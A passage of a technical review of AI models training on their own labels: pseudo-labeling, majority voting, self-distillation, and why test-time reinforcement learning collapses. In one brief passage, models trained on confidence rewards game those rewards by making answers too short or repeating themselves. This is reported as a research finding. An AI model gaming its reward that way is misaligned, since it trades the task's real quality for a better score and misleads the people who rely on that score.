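The third system is Whisper large-v3, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2023. According to OpenAI's *whisper large v3* model card, it was trained on 1 million hours of "weakly labeled" audio, which had existing transcripts of uneven quality, and 4 million hours that the previous model, large-v2, had transcribed. The new model made 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2. An early version of the card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives this figure alongside an error rate below 60% on two public test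 sets, so the figure may exclude the languages that Whisper handles worst.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the pseudo-labels, because OpenAI also gave the model a finer-grained audio representation and more weakly labeled audio than the 680,000 hours used to train large-v2. Of the three cases, only Noisy Student gives a figure for what self-labeling added, and that figure includes the effect of training the student on distorted images.

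### Why the student gets a harder view

Xie and colleagues used the teacher's full probabilities as labels, such as 0.8 for "dragonfly" and 0.2 for "bullfrog". A student that already gives exactly the same probabilities for a photo learns nothing from it. New photos alone therefore don't prevent the standstill described in the circularity argument.

They therefore let the teacher label the clean photo and gave the student a distorted copy, perhaps shifted, rotated or recolored. For example, the teacher might recognize a dragonfly in a sharp photo but call the same insect a bullfrog if the photo were dark and tilted. The student gets the dark, tilted version with the label "dragonfly". It can match that label only by relying on features that survive the distortion, so it learns to classify a picture that its teacher would have got wrong. This training also leads the student to give neighbors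 the same answer, as the expansion theorem requires.

Xie and colleagues also made the student's task harder by switching off random parts of its network during training, while the teacher used its whole network to produce the labels. They compare the teacher to a committee and the student to a single member who has to reproduce the committee's combined verdict.

To measure the effect of the noise, they removed it step by step from the student's training on pseudo-labeled photos. For this test, they used a smaller network and kept the teacher and student the same size.

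| Training | 1.3 million pseudo-labeled photos | 130 million pseudo-labeled photos |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Self-training with all the noise | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Without distorted images | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Without any noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise for the teacher as well | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Removing the noise eliminates the gain with the smaller set of photos and reduces it to 0.3 points with the larger set. Xie and colleagues tentatively attribute the remaining gain to randomness in the training process. The differences are only a few tenths of a point, so the exact values deserve little weight, but accuracy falls in both columns as the noise is removed. Adding noise to the teacher also lowers accuracy, presumably because it makes the labels worse.

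AlphaFold 2 used the same idea but handicapped the final model in a different way. For each protein, it takes in related sequences from other organisms, since positions that change together in evolution are often close together in the folded structure. The initial model made its predictions from the full set of these sequences. The final model had to reproduce those predictions from a sample of the sequences and, often, from only a fragment of the protein.

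The choice of distortion adds outside information about the labels, even though no human labels the extra photos. A mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored "b" is a "d". Engineers who mirror the training photos are telling the model that left and right don't affect the answer, which they know because they understand the task.

### Why OpenAI first removed machine transcripts and later made them

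OpenAI's 4 million hours of machine transcripts seem surprising because OpenAI had tried to keep such transcripts out of the training data for the first Whisper. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected audio with transcripts from the internet and noticed that older speech recognition systems had produced many of the transcripts. They wrote rules to detect and remove these. For instance, a transcript entirely in capitals is very unlikely to come from a person, and some systems never write a comma. After training a first model, they manually inspected large sources on which it had a high error rate and found machine captions that the rules had missed. They wanted to keep Whisper from learning "transcript-ese", and cited evidence that training on a mix of human and machine text can significantly impair translation systems.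 They also presented their results as achieved without self-training, which was then a standard technique in large-scale speech recognition.

Both decisions can be right because the labelers were different. The web captions came from various unknown systems, many presumably worse than the model OpenAI was trying to build. Their faults were also systematic, and a model that trains on captions without commas will learn to leave commas out. Large-v2 was a single model that OpenAI had tested against human transcripts, and it had learned its punctuation mostly from people. It made mistakes, but large-v3 was a closely related model and would probably have made many of the same ones anyway.

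A rough test is to compare the labeler with a model trained without its labels. An old captioning system does worse than that model, so its transcripts make the new model worse. Large-v2 is about as good as that model, so its transcripts do limited harm, and the additional audio can add voices, accents and background noise that the original transcripts didn't cover. This is an inference from the two sets of choices, and confirming it would require a version of large-v3 trained without the pseudo-labels.

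Later descriptions of a training set can easily omit the distinction between human and machine labels. The card for OpenAI's *whisper large v3 turbo*, a faster version of the same model, describes the training set as more than 5 million hours of "labeled data", although a predecessor had labeled about four-fifths of it.

### Current systems

Researchers still use the basic method in specialized fields. *NeoaPred*, a 2024 program that predicts how protein fragments bind to certain immune system molecules, followed AlphaFold's procedure closely. An initial model predicted 48,930 structures, and the developers kept the 7,860 (about one in six) with a confidence score of at least 92 out of 100.

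In speech recognition, models also help check existing transcripts. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (2026) describes an earlier project that ran a recognizer on each recording and dropped the example if the recognizer's output had a character error rate above 50% against the supplied transcript. That project never tested whether the filtering helped, and the 2026 paper describes the effect of filtering on very large collections as "largely unexplored".

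Much of the newer research on self-labeling studies language models that write solutions to problems, where the cluster assumption is less helpful. The questions "what is 17 × 23?" and "what is 17 × 24?" differ by one digit but have different answers, so a correct answer to one can't be used to correct a mistake on the other. Two wordings of the same question do share an answer, so carefully chosen neighbors can still help. Majority voting avoids the problem by comparing many answers to the same question.

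## What extra computation adds to a model's own labels

Voting brings in nothing from outside. There are no new emails and no answer key, and the model simply answers the same question many times. Suppose it answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time. If it draws 25 independent samples, the majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ from k = 13 to 25 of C(25, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(25−k) ≈ 0.85

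C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 25 samples are right. The majority-vote label is therefore right about 85% of the time, and a model that learned to give the majority answer would do about as well with a single sample. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority-vote label is right only about 15% of the time.

The 60% has to hold for each question, not just on average. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which averages 60%. The vote is almost always right on the first half but right less than 2% of the time on the second, so voting lowers the labels' overall accuracy from 60% to about 51%. More samples wouldn't help, because they all share the model's bias on each question.

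When a question has many possible answers, voting can find the right one even if the model is right less than half the time. If the model gets 17 × 23 right 30% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the most common answer in a large enough sample will almost certainly be 391.

### What the data processing inequality rules out

The rise from 60% to 85% looks like a breach of the data processing inequality, the theorem behind the "no new information" objection. For right answers W, a model X and labels Y that the model makes without outside help, the limit is:

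I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

A model's own labels can't contain more information about the right answers than the model does, even when they are chosen by voting. The model's probabilities already determine which answer will win a large vote, so anyone who could read those probabilities directly would learn nothing from the samples. A large vote is just a more reliable way to find the model's most probable answer than a single sample.

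The theorem does rule out learning facts the model has no information about. If the training data contained nothing about which newsletters a particular reader wants, the model can't learn this from even a million of its own samples.

The data processing inequality is a much weaker objection to self-labeling when the answer follows from the question. Only one pair of primes multiplies to 8,633, so in the theorem's sense the number already contains all the information about them. Finding out that they are 89 and 97 still takes work, but the theorem measures what an observer with unlimited time could extract. For that observer, nothing about the primes is uncertain once the number is known, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is true but doesn't limit how much better a model can get at factoring.

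### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for observers who don't have unlimited time. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the average surprise under the best method in that set, and the usable information in X is how much X reduces it:

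H_𝒱(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) over methods f in 𝒱

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. Their main example is an encrypted message that reveals whether an opponent will attack, where the odds beforehand are even. An analyst who can't break the cipher still puts the chance of attack at 50%, so the usable information is 0 bits. Once a computer decrypts the message, the analyst is certain, and the usable information is 1 bit. The ordinary mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because unlimited computing would break the cipher.

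Xu, Zhao and colleagues describe this as creating information "in violation of the data processing inequality". *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to assess datasets, says there is no violation because processing only makes existing information more usable. That description seems better, since the theorem concerns a different quantity from the one both papers measure. Both papers agree that processed data can be much easier to learn from.

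In self-labeling, the limited observer is the model answering once, and decryption corresponds to a slower procedure, such as taking a vote over 25 samples. Labels from the slower procedure can therefore improve the model's single answers. The comparison is imperfect because decryption recovers the true message, whereas a vote can produce a wrong answer, which training then makes the model more likely to give.

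A newer measure describes how much a limited learner can absorb from a dataset. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, look for the program that gives the shortest description of the data X, among programs that run within a time limit T:

P* = the program P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the surprise that remains when the program predicts the data. The length of the program that minimizes their sum is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure a learner with this time limit can find. Coin flips have almost none, because no program helps predict them. A string like 010101… also has very little, because a tiny program predicts all of it.

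The measure helps explain how AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, could learn chess from the rules alone. The rules and the training procedure are short, so by the classical measures training adds almost no information. Yet the finished network stores megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics. For an observer with limited time, a description of the training procedure is very different from the result of running it for thousands of processor-hours.

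Computation doesn't always produce something learnable, though. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 on-or-off cells and repeatedly updated every cell by a fixed rule that depends on the cell and its two neighbors. They then trained language models to take the starting row and predict the row after 48 updates. They did this with three rules that are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. With the first, the models learned the pattern quickly and had nothing left to learn. With the second, they made no progress because they couldn't distinguish the result from randomness. With the third, they kept improving as training went on.

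Epiplexity doesn't measure whether what the learner absorbs is true or useful for a particular task. This matters less in chess and the rows of cells, where fixed rules determine each outcome, but a model that labels its own data has to rely on its own judgment of which answers are good.

### Answers that are easier to rate than to produce

The theory of sharpening, by Huang and colleagues, starts from that judgment. They call the score a model gives its own answer a self-reward. It could be a written grade or a measure of confidence, but in their theorems it is the log-probability of the whole answer:

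r_self(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to question x. A sharpened model is one that nearly always gives the answer with the highest self-reward.

A model can give one answer the highest probability and still fail to produce it, because it writes one word at a time. Suppose answers are two words long, and the model gives "A" a 60% chance of being the first word and "B" a 40% chance. After "A", four words are equally likely, so each answer starting with "A" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. After "B", one word has a 90% chance, so the answer made of "B" and that word has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. This is the most likely answer, but a model that always picks the most likely next word will miss it by starting with "A".

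When answers are hundreds of words long, the most likely one might have a probability of one in a thousand. The model can score it by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each word, but finding it requires searching a set of candidates that grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every instance.

One remedy is to sample many answers, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune the model on it. This works only if the samples include the top-rated answer, y*, often enough. Huang and colleagues express this condition through a coverage coefficient:

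C_cov = average over questions of 1 / π(y*(x) | x)

If the top-rated answer has a probability of 0.5 on nine questions in ten and 0.001 on the tenth, the coefficient is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 102. A few questions where the top-rated answer is improbable can therefore account for nearly all of the coefficient. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to this coefficient.

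It is enough for training to raise the likeliest answer's probability above one half, because picking the likeliest word at every step is then certain to produce that answer. In the two-word example, raising the probability from 0.36 to just over 0.5 would make further sampling unnecessary.

None of this guarantees that the top-rated answer is correct. Huang and colleagues treat the link between self-reward and quality as an empirical question, which they tested with seven models on six tasks. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model considered most probable. This often beat picking the most likely word at each step, and fine-tuning on the selected answers also helped in the cases they tried.

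Different self-rewards can also favor different answers. Suppose the correct answer is 391, and ten differently worded solutions reach it, each with a probability of 0.05, while one solution reaches 381 with a probability of 0.08. A reward for the most probable single text favors 381. A vote on final answers adds up the ten correct solutions, so 391 wins by 50% to 8%.

### Fine-tuning on unchecked programs

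*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method in which the model doesn't even rate its answers. The researchers, at Apple, had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming-contest problems, then fine-tuned the same model on those solutions. They didn't run the programs, and their only filter removed empty responses and single-line stubs.

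The sampling settings matter here. Most of the models sampled at a temperature above 1, which makes unlikely tokens (words or pieces of words) more probable. A cutoff then discarded most of the unlikely tokens. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, for example, the cutoff narrowed the choice at each step to the 20 most likely tokens, then kept only the smallest group of those that made up 80% of the probability. GPT-OSS-20B had no cutoff.

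The test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems from February to May 2025. The scores are the percentage of single attempts that solved the problem.

| Model | Sampling temperature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% | 55.3% |
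| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% | 74.4% |

The smallest gain, 2.1 points, amounts to fewer than three problems, so it could easily be noise. The largest is harder to dismiss because the model that made it, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, also gained 8.5 points on an older set of 374 problems. Better sampling settings don't explain it either, since the original model never scored above 43.5% on the newer set at any temperature Zhang and colleagues tried.

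They also derive the result that plain sampling gives an average update of zero, so the altered sampling has to be the source of the change. For each token, the training loss splits into three parts plus a constant:

loss = −log K + (1 − T) · H + T · D + constant

K is the total probability the model gives to the tokens that survived the cutoff, so the first part pushes probability away from the discarded tokens. H measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the survivors. When the sampling temperature T is above 1, the factor (1 − T) is negative, so the second part favors a more even spread. D measures how far the model has moved from its original preferences among the survivors, and the third part keeps that distance small.

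Zhang and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two kinds of position in code. At a "lock", such as the token after "if n ==", only one continuation is right. At a "fork", such as the start of a function, several approaches could work. A high temperature lets the model explore at forks but causes errors at locks, while a low temperature reduces those errors but limits exploration. After training, few tokens remain likely at locks but several do at forks, so the model can explore at a higher temperature with fewer errors.

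The paper illustrates this with a small artificial task with one fork followed by three locks. Training raises the probability of the right token at each lock from 75% to 94.8%, so the chance of passing all three rises from 42% to 85%. The real model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, shows a similar pattern. On hard problems, its chance of at least one success in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, which would be surprising if training had only made it repeat its most common answer.

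Another test makes it doubtful that the model was learning from correct programs. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 and removed the cutoff, which turned much of the training data into gibberish. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, yet training on them raised the score from 42.4% to 48.1%. The explanation doesn't fully account for this. Their mathematics implies that a model that fitted such data perfectly would behave like the original at a higher temperature, but the original never scored that high in their tests. Either they didn't test high enough temperatures, or the model improved partly because it fitted the data imperfectly.

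The cutoff in Sumit and colleagues' trivia experiment produced no such gain. A likely reason is that one stray token can ruin a program in hundreds of places, so a model can get much better at coding just by making fewer slips, while answering a trivia question mostly requires knowing the fact.

Training on contest problems also made the smaller models worse at some other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell commands, and from 61.3% to 55.0% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 8B Llama model began to answer some of the mathematics problems with blocks of code. The two 30B models changed little outside contest programming.

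### Gains measured against a model that never trained

Small gains are hard to interpret because a model's scores vary even without training. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by evaluating an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B the same way as their trained versions. With one answer per problem at temperature 0, the untrained copy seemed to learn 6 of 200 problems and forget 9 between two runs. Most of these changes disappeared when the server handled requests one at a time instead of many together.

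A common test for new ability has the same weakness. It counts a problem as newly solved if the original model failed all of, say, 128 attempts and the trained model succeeds at least once. By this test, the untrained copy "newly solved" 7 of 25 problems. Xu, Yan and colleagues therefore pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked whether each problem's success rate rose significantly above that baseline. The untrained model showed no gains by this measure.

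They then compared ways of choosing the training solutions, testing them on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B on its own solutions that agreed with its majority vote, and another on its own solutions that matched the answer key, as in STaR. They trained a third by reinforcement learning with the vote as the reward, and it collapsed into endless repetition in all three runs. For comparison, they trained another version on solutions by a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

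The untrained model had solved 22 of the 60 problems at most five times each in 1,408 attempts. Training on the larger model's solutions improved 8 to 11 of these 22, depending on the run, compared with 0 to 2 for the three kinds of self-training. It also raised accuracy across all the problems by 13 to 16 points, but a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that this general improvement explained the difference on the rarely solved problems.

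Even the version with the answer key improved only two of the 22. Checking solutions against a key removes wrong ones but can't add any that the model never writes. The larger model presumably contributed methods that Qwen3-8B would rarely have tried.

The evidence is much weaker for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Across the runs, training on the teacher's solutions improved results on five of them and majority-vote training improved results on two, but chance could easily produce that difference. Xu, Yan and colleagues therefore limit their claim to rarely solved problems. They trained one family of models for only three rounds and updated only a small set of added parameters. Longer or larger training might do better.

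The self-trained models also lost some abilities. On 1,163 problems chosen to make losses visible, the answer-key version stopped reliably solving 106 that it had solved before and the majority-vote version 88, compared with a typical 8 for the untrained model. Average accuracy in the answer-key run still rose by 5.6 points.

### Labels assembled from solved parts

A model can make better labels for problems it can't yet solve directly if those problems break into parts it can handle. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small model that could add numbers of three to seven digits made its own labels for longer sums. For example, a program can join the model's answers 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 into 1133 + 2244 = 3377. The model then trains to produce the long answer directly, so the next round can use longer pieces.

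After eight rounds, the training sums had up to 23 digits, and the model was reliable well beyond its original range. Training it on direct answers to the same long sums gave little or no improvement. As a hypothetical example, if the model gets each short sum right 99% of the time, a label made from two of them is right about 98% of the time, while the model's direct answer to the long sum might almost always be wrong.

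Shin and colleagues found three ways for this to fail:

- The parts can be wrong. In a task that involved finding a path through connected rooms, a starting model that was 99.4% accurate on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms. One that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%.
- The joining rule can be wrong. Since 60 + 45 = 105, joining 11 + 22 and 60 + 45 gives 33105 for 1160 + 2245, when the right answer is 3405. The researchers discarded cases where a digit carried over from one block to the next. The trained model could still solve such sums, probably because it had learned to carry within blocks.
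- The labels can miss some kinds of answer altogether. In a task about the longest run of one symbol, joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule only compares the runs in each half and gives four. Discarding these cases removes the wrong labels but leaves no examples of longer runs, and accuracy on them fell almost to zero once the true run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half.

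They also tested the method on short shell programs, where the model wrote a command for each step and a program joined the commands in order. The composed labels were again more accurate than direct ones, and training on them helped with programs longer than those in the training data. The training helped less with commands that did not appear in the composed examples.

In addition to the extra computation, the method relies on people, who supplied the rules for splitting problems and joining the answers and knew when carrying would make the addition rule fail. As with the distorted photos in Noisy Student, the rules contain knowledge about which answers are correct.

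### New ability or easier access

Researchers disagree about whether such training adds ability or only makes existing ability easier to reach. Xu, Yan and colleagues summarize the debate, much of which concerns reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way solve more problems on the first attempt, but that the original models overtake them when both get many attempts. This suggests that training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already write. Liu and colleagues (2025), however, argue that training does add new ability if it runs long enough.

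Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A practical definition has to fix the number of attempts, because a language model that samples without a cutoff gives every possible text some probability above zero. With unlimited attempts it could already write every proof, so no training could give it a new ability. Whether a model counts as having an ability can depend on the number of attempts chosen. Even 128 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%.

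Both descriptions can fit the same result, as they do for the addition model. Before the later rounds of training, the model could already help solve a 20-digit sum if a program split the sum into parts and joined the answers. The later rounds let it give the answer directly. The information was available all along, but someone who typed in the whole sum would have got a wrong answer before that training and would probably get the right one afterwards.

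The Apple result is inconclusive. Training raised the model's success rate on hard problems whether it had one attempt or five, so the model didn't just become more consistent. But Zhang and colleagues report scores only for one and five attempts, and the original model might do as well as the trained one if both had several hundred.

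## What happens to labeling errors over repeated rounds

If a model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question, a majority vote over its answers will label that question incorrectly. The error reinforcement objection is that training on this label makes the wrong answer more common in the next vote, so a mistake the model made 60% of the time could eventually become one it always makes. But training reinforces correct majority answers in the same way, so repeated voting could help or hurt overall. The result also depends on how much training on one question changes the answers to others.

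### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an early loop of this kind in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), which trains a model on the test questions without the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training uses 32 of the 64, giving each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The labels are then recomputed from the updated model's answers, so they change along with the model.

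After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. The trained model's single answers were right more often than the original model's majority votes, which it couldn't have achieved by copying those votes.

Some of the gain may have come from shorter answers. Most of the models had a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller model's average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 during training, so it probably hit the limit less often. That model also gained 45 points on the easiest problems and only 17 on the hardest, which fits the idea that voting depends on what a model can already do.

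Zuo and colleagues also explain why training can survive many wrong labels. At the start of training on AIME, the vote was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose ten attempts at 17 × 23 give 381 three times, the correct 391 once, and six other wrong answers once each. The most common answer, 381, becomes the label, so the three 381s get a reward of 1 and the 391 gets a 0, all wrongly. But the other six answers are also wrong and correctly get a 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

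The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because the correct rewards all go to answers that training discourages. The only answer training directly encourages here is 381, so on this question the loop still pushes the model toward a wrong answer.

### Why the leading answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved where that push leads. They start from a standard training goal, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty has a weight β, and a smaller β allows bigger changes. If p is the probability of the leading answer, the best possible result of one round is:

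p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. An answer that starts with a probability of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) rises to about 80% after one round (4.1 to 1), 92% after two (11 to 1) and 97% after three (30 to 1). The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so these numbers are the same whether the leading answer is 391 or 381.

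By the theorem, the probability converges to 1, and near the end the remaining gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. The theorem assumes that the leading answer never changes, that every update makes at least a minimum amount of progress, and that the current model is the reference in each round. If engineers kept the original model as the reference throughout, the best result for this answer would stay at 80%.

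Each update in real training moves only part of the way, but He and colleagues found the predicted pattern. They trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 answers per vote. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the probability, and all had more than 98% after 50 updates.

The more likely answer loses more often when each vote includes fewer answers. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and a second answer 40% of the time, the second wins an eight-answer vote 17% of the time and ties 23% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling error from the bias that would remain with unlimited answers. More answers reduce the sampling error, but the bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

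### Early gains and later decline

Using about 17,000 mathematics problems, He and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote labels and another with true labels. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote version at first matched or beat the version trained with true labels. Then its accuracy fell, while its reward for agreeing with the majority kept rising.

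Researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of answers, and tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the problems.

The other rewards sometimes failed in stranger ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favors short answers, so the model's answers became too brief. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, which a model can also achieve by repeating itself. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and one of the confidence rewards.

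They also trained on 25 problems one at a time, to see whether the loop corrects mistakes or entrenches them. These runs used a confidence reward instead of the vote. After 100 passes, the model's top answer had changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model mostly became more confident in its original top answer.

These results support the objection for a single question, and for a large set of questions if training goes on long enough. But they don't explain the early gains.

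In seven models trained under deliberately harsh settings, accuracy collapsed after 14 to 195 updates. The models that collapsed later also gained more from training on true labels, so He and colleagues propose the collapse point as an efficient test of how well a model will respond to ordinary reinforcement learning. They say the test needs no true labels, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones. Someone without true labels couldn't identify that point, because they would see only the reward rising.

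### Small datasets and wrong votes that help

Dataset size strongly affects whether the model collapses. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It reached near-unanimous votes without a general decline when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, and the 32-problem runs never collapsed while the 512-problem runs always did. They attribute the difference to a model's ability to memorize answers to a few problems through small, local changes. After 600 updates, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original as the one trained on 512.

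A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the original model's majority vote was wrong. After 100 updates, none of the labels was correct, but accuracy on two sets of other problems had still improved.

They found something similar with single problems. They trained a separate version of the model on each of six problems where its most confident answer was mostly wrong, then tested each version on two problems outside the training set. Every version's answers to both test problems went from wrong to right. However, both problems had already gone from wrong to right in the earlier single-problem runs, so they were known to be easy to correct. The use of a Qwen model is another reason for caution, since other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness.

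### Why wrong labels can cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for the early gains. A theory that treats each question separately can't account for TTRL's result on MATH-500, where the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only made the model more certain of its original majority answer to each question, the vote would have stayed the same. Training on some questions must have changed the model's answers to others.

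In practice, each update combines many questions, which all change the same parameters. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question accounted for less than 1% of the change in its own answers. How much a wrong label matters therefore depends on whether its effect adds to those of other wrong labels or cancels against them.

We can think of each contribution as an arrow that shows which way it moves the parameters. For B arrows of typical length s, the combined length is given by:

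(combined length)² = B · s² · (1 + (B − 1) · ρ)

Here ρ measures how well the arrows line up with one another, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. Suppose 64 labels in a batch of 256 are wrong, and each adds an error of length 1. The combined length of these errors is 8 if they point in unrelated directions and 64 if they all point the same way. On Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.022 for questions where the vote gave the correct label. With that ρ, 256 arrows of length 1 have a combined length of about 41. The correct signal would easily outweigh unrelated errors but not identical ones.

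They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by flipping the true rewards either at random or by a shared rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. They then estimated how closely the average update matched the direction of the update from true labels. A value of 1 means the same direction, and a negative value means the update points partly backward.

| Source of the rewards | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with true labels |
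|---|---|---|
| True rewards, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| True rewards, flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

The estimates above 1 are sampling error. Majority-vote updates also agreed with true-label updates, within the margin of error, on four other models. In the first batch of one training run, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. The other questions in the batch had moved the model in a useful direction.

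The force of the error reinforcement objection therefore depends on the pattern of wrong labels as well as their number, because random errors in 30% of labels can do less damage than systematic errors in 10%. Self-training should be most dangerous where a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, for example because of a common misconception. The spam filter could probably cope with scattered mistakes, but no amount of averaging would remove a tendency to mark every email from a bank as spam.

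True labels still gave better results after 20 updates. On MATH-500, the share of problems that Qwen3-4B-Base got right by a vote of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true labels. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with majority-vote labels and 26.2 with true labels. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors from successive updates were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than chance would predict. Twenty updates may be too few to show the long-term effect. The theory also explains the early success of majority voting better than the later decline.

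### Why more problems can make the decline worse

The decline may come from a small shared error that grows. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, built a simplified model of this process to explain why small sets of problems are safe and large ones aren't.

Imagine a filter with some parameters that affect only one email each and one parameter that makes every email look more like spam. The filter's log-odds of spam for email i are:

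z_i = u_i + λv

The number u_i is specific to that email, v is the general leaning toward "spam", and λ sets how strongly that leaning affects each email. At first, half the emails lean toward "spam" and half toward "not spam", so their pushes on v roughly cancel. But the votes involve chance, so v eventually moves a little toward one label, say "spam". More emails then get "spam" as their majority label, which pushes v further toward "spam".

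When the vote has three samples, a shared push grows for emails whose probability of spam is between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, the filter is confident enough that the push dies away. The outcome therefore depends on whether the filter becomes confident about each email before the shared push is strong enough to change its label.

Adding emails slows down only one side of the race. With twice as many emails, training visits each one half as often, so each stays undecided for twice as long. The leaning collects pushes from all of them and grows as fast as before. Ding derives a critical number of emails, above which the leaning wins:

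N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² · G)

The constant 2.6 comes from simulations, and G depends on the filter's initial confidence. If the filter starts about 62% confident in each label, G is about 0.51. With λ at 0.1, the formula then gives a critical number of about 510, and the simulations gave 536. Below this number, the simulated filter kept its initial accuracy of about 80%. Above it, every email ended up with the same label, accuracy fell to chance, and the reward for agreement reached its maximum. If the filter started confident enough, no number of emails caused a collapse.

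Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network that compared the sums of two groups of three digits. When the design ruled out a shared leaning, the network never collapsed. Adding one back caused collapse, in nearly every run if the leaning was strong enough. This is good evidence that a shared leaning can cause collapse, but the formula was less successful at predicting it. Ding trained each network briefly on true labels, then used its state after this training to predict whether self-labeling would make it collapse. The best predictions were right in 71% of cases, no more often than predicting collapse every time.

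Rewarding the small network for keeping its answers balanced overall stopped it from giving the same answer to everything. Its accuracy still fell to chance, because it settled on a different pattern that was balanced but unrelated to the task.

Ding's theory and Wilson and colleagues' measurements are fairly consistent. Errors specific to single questions mostly cancel, while an error shared by many questions can grow even if it starts small. However, Ding didn't test a large language model, and Wilson and colleagues didn't follow one long enough to see it collapse, so the link between the two is plausible but unproven.

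### Why there can be a best number of rounds

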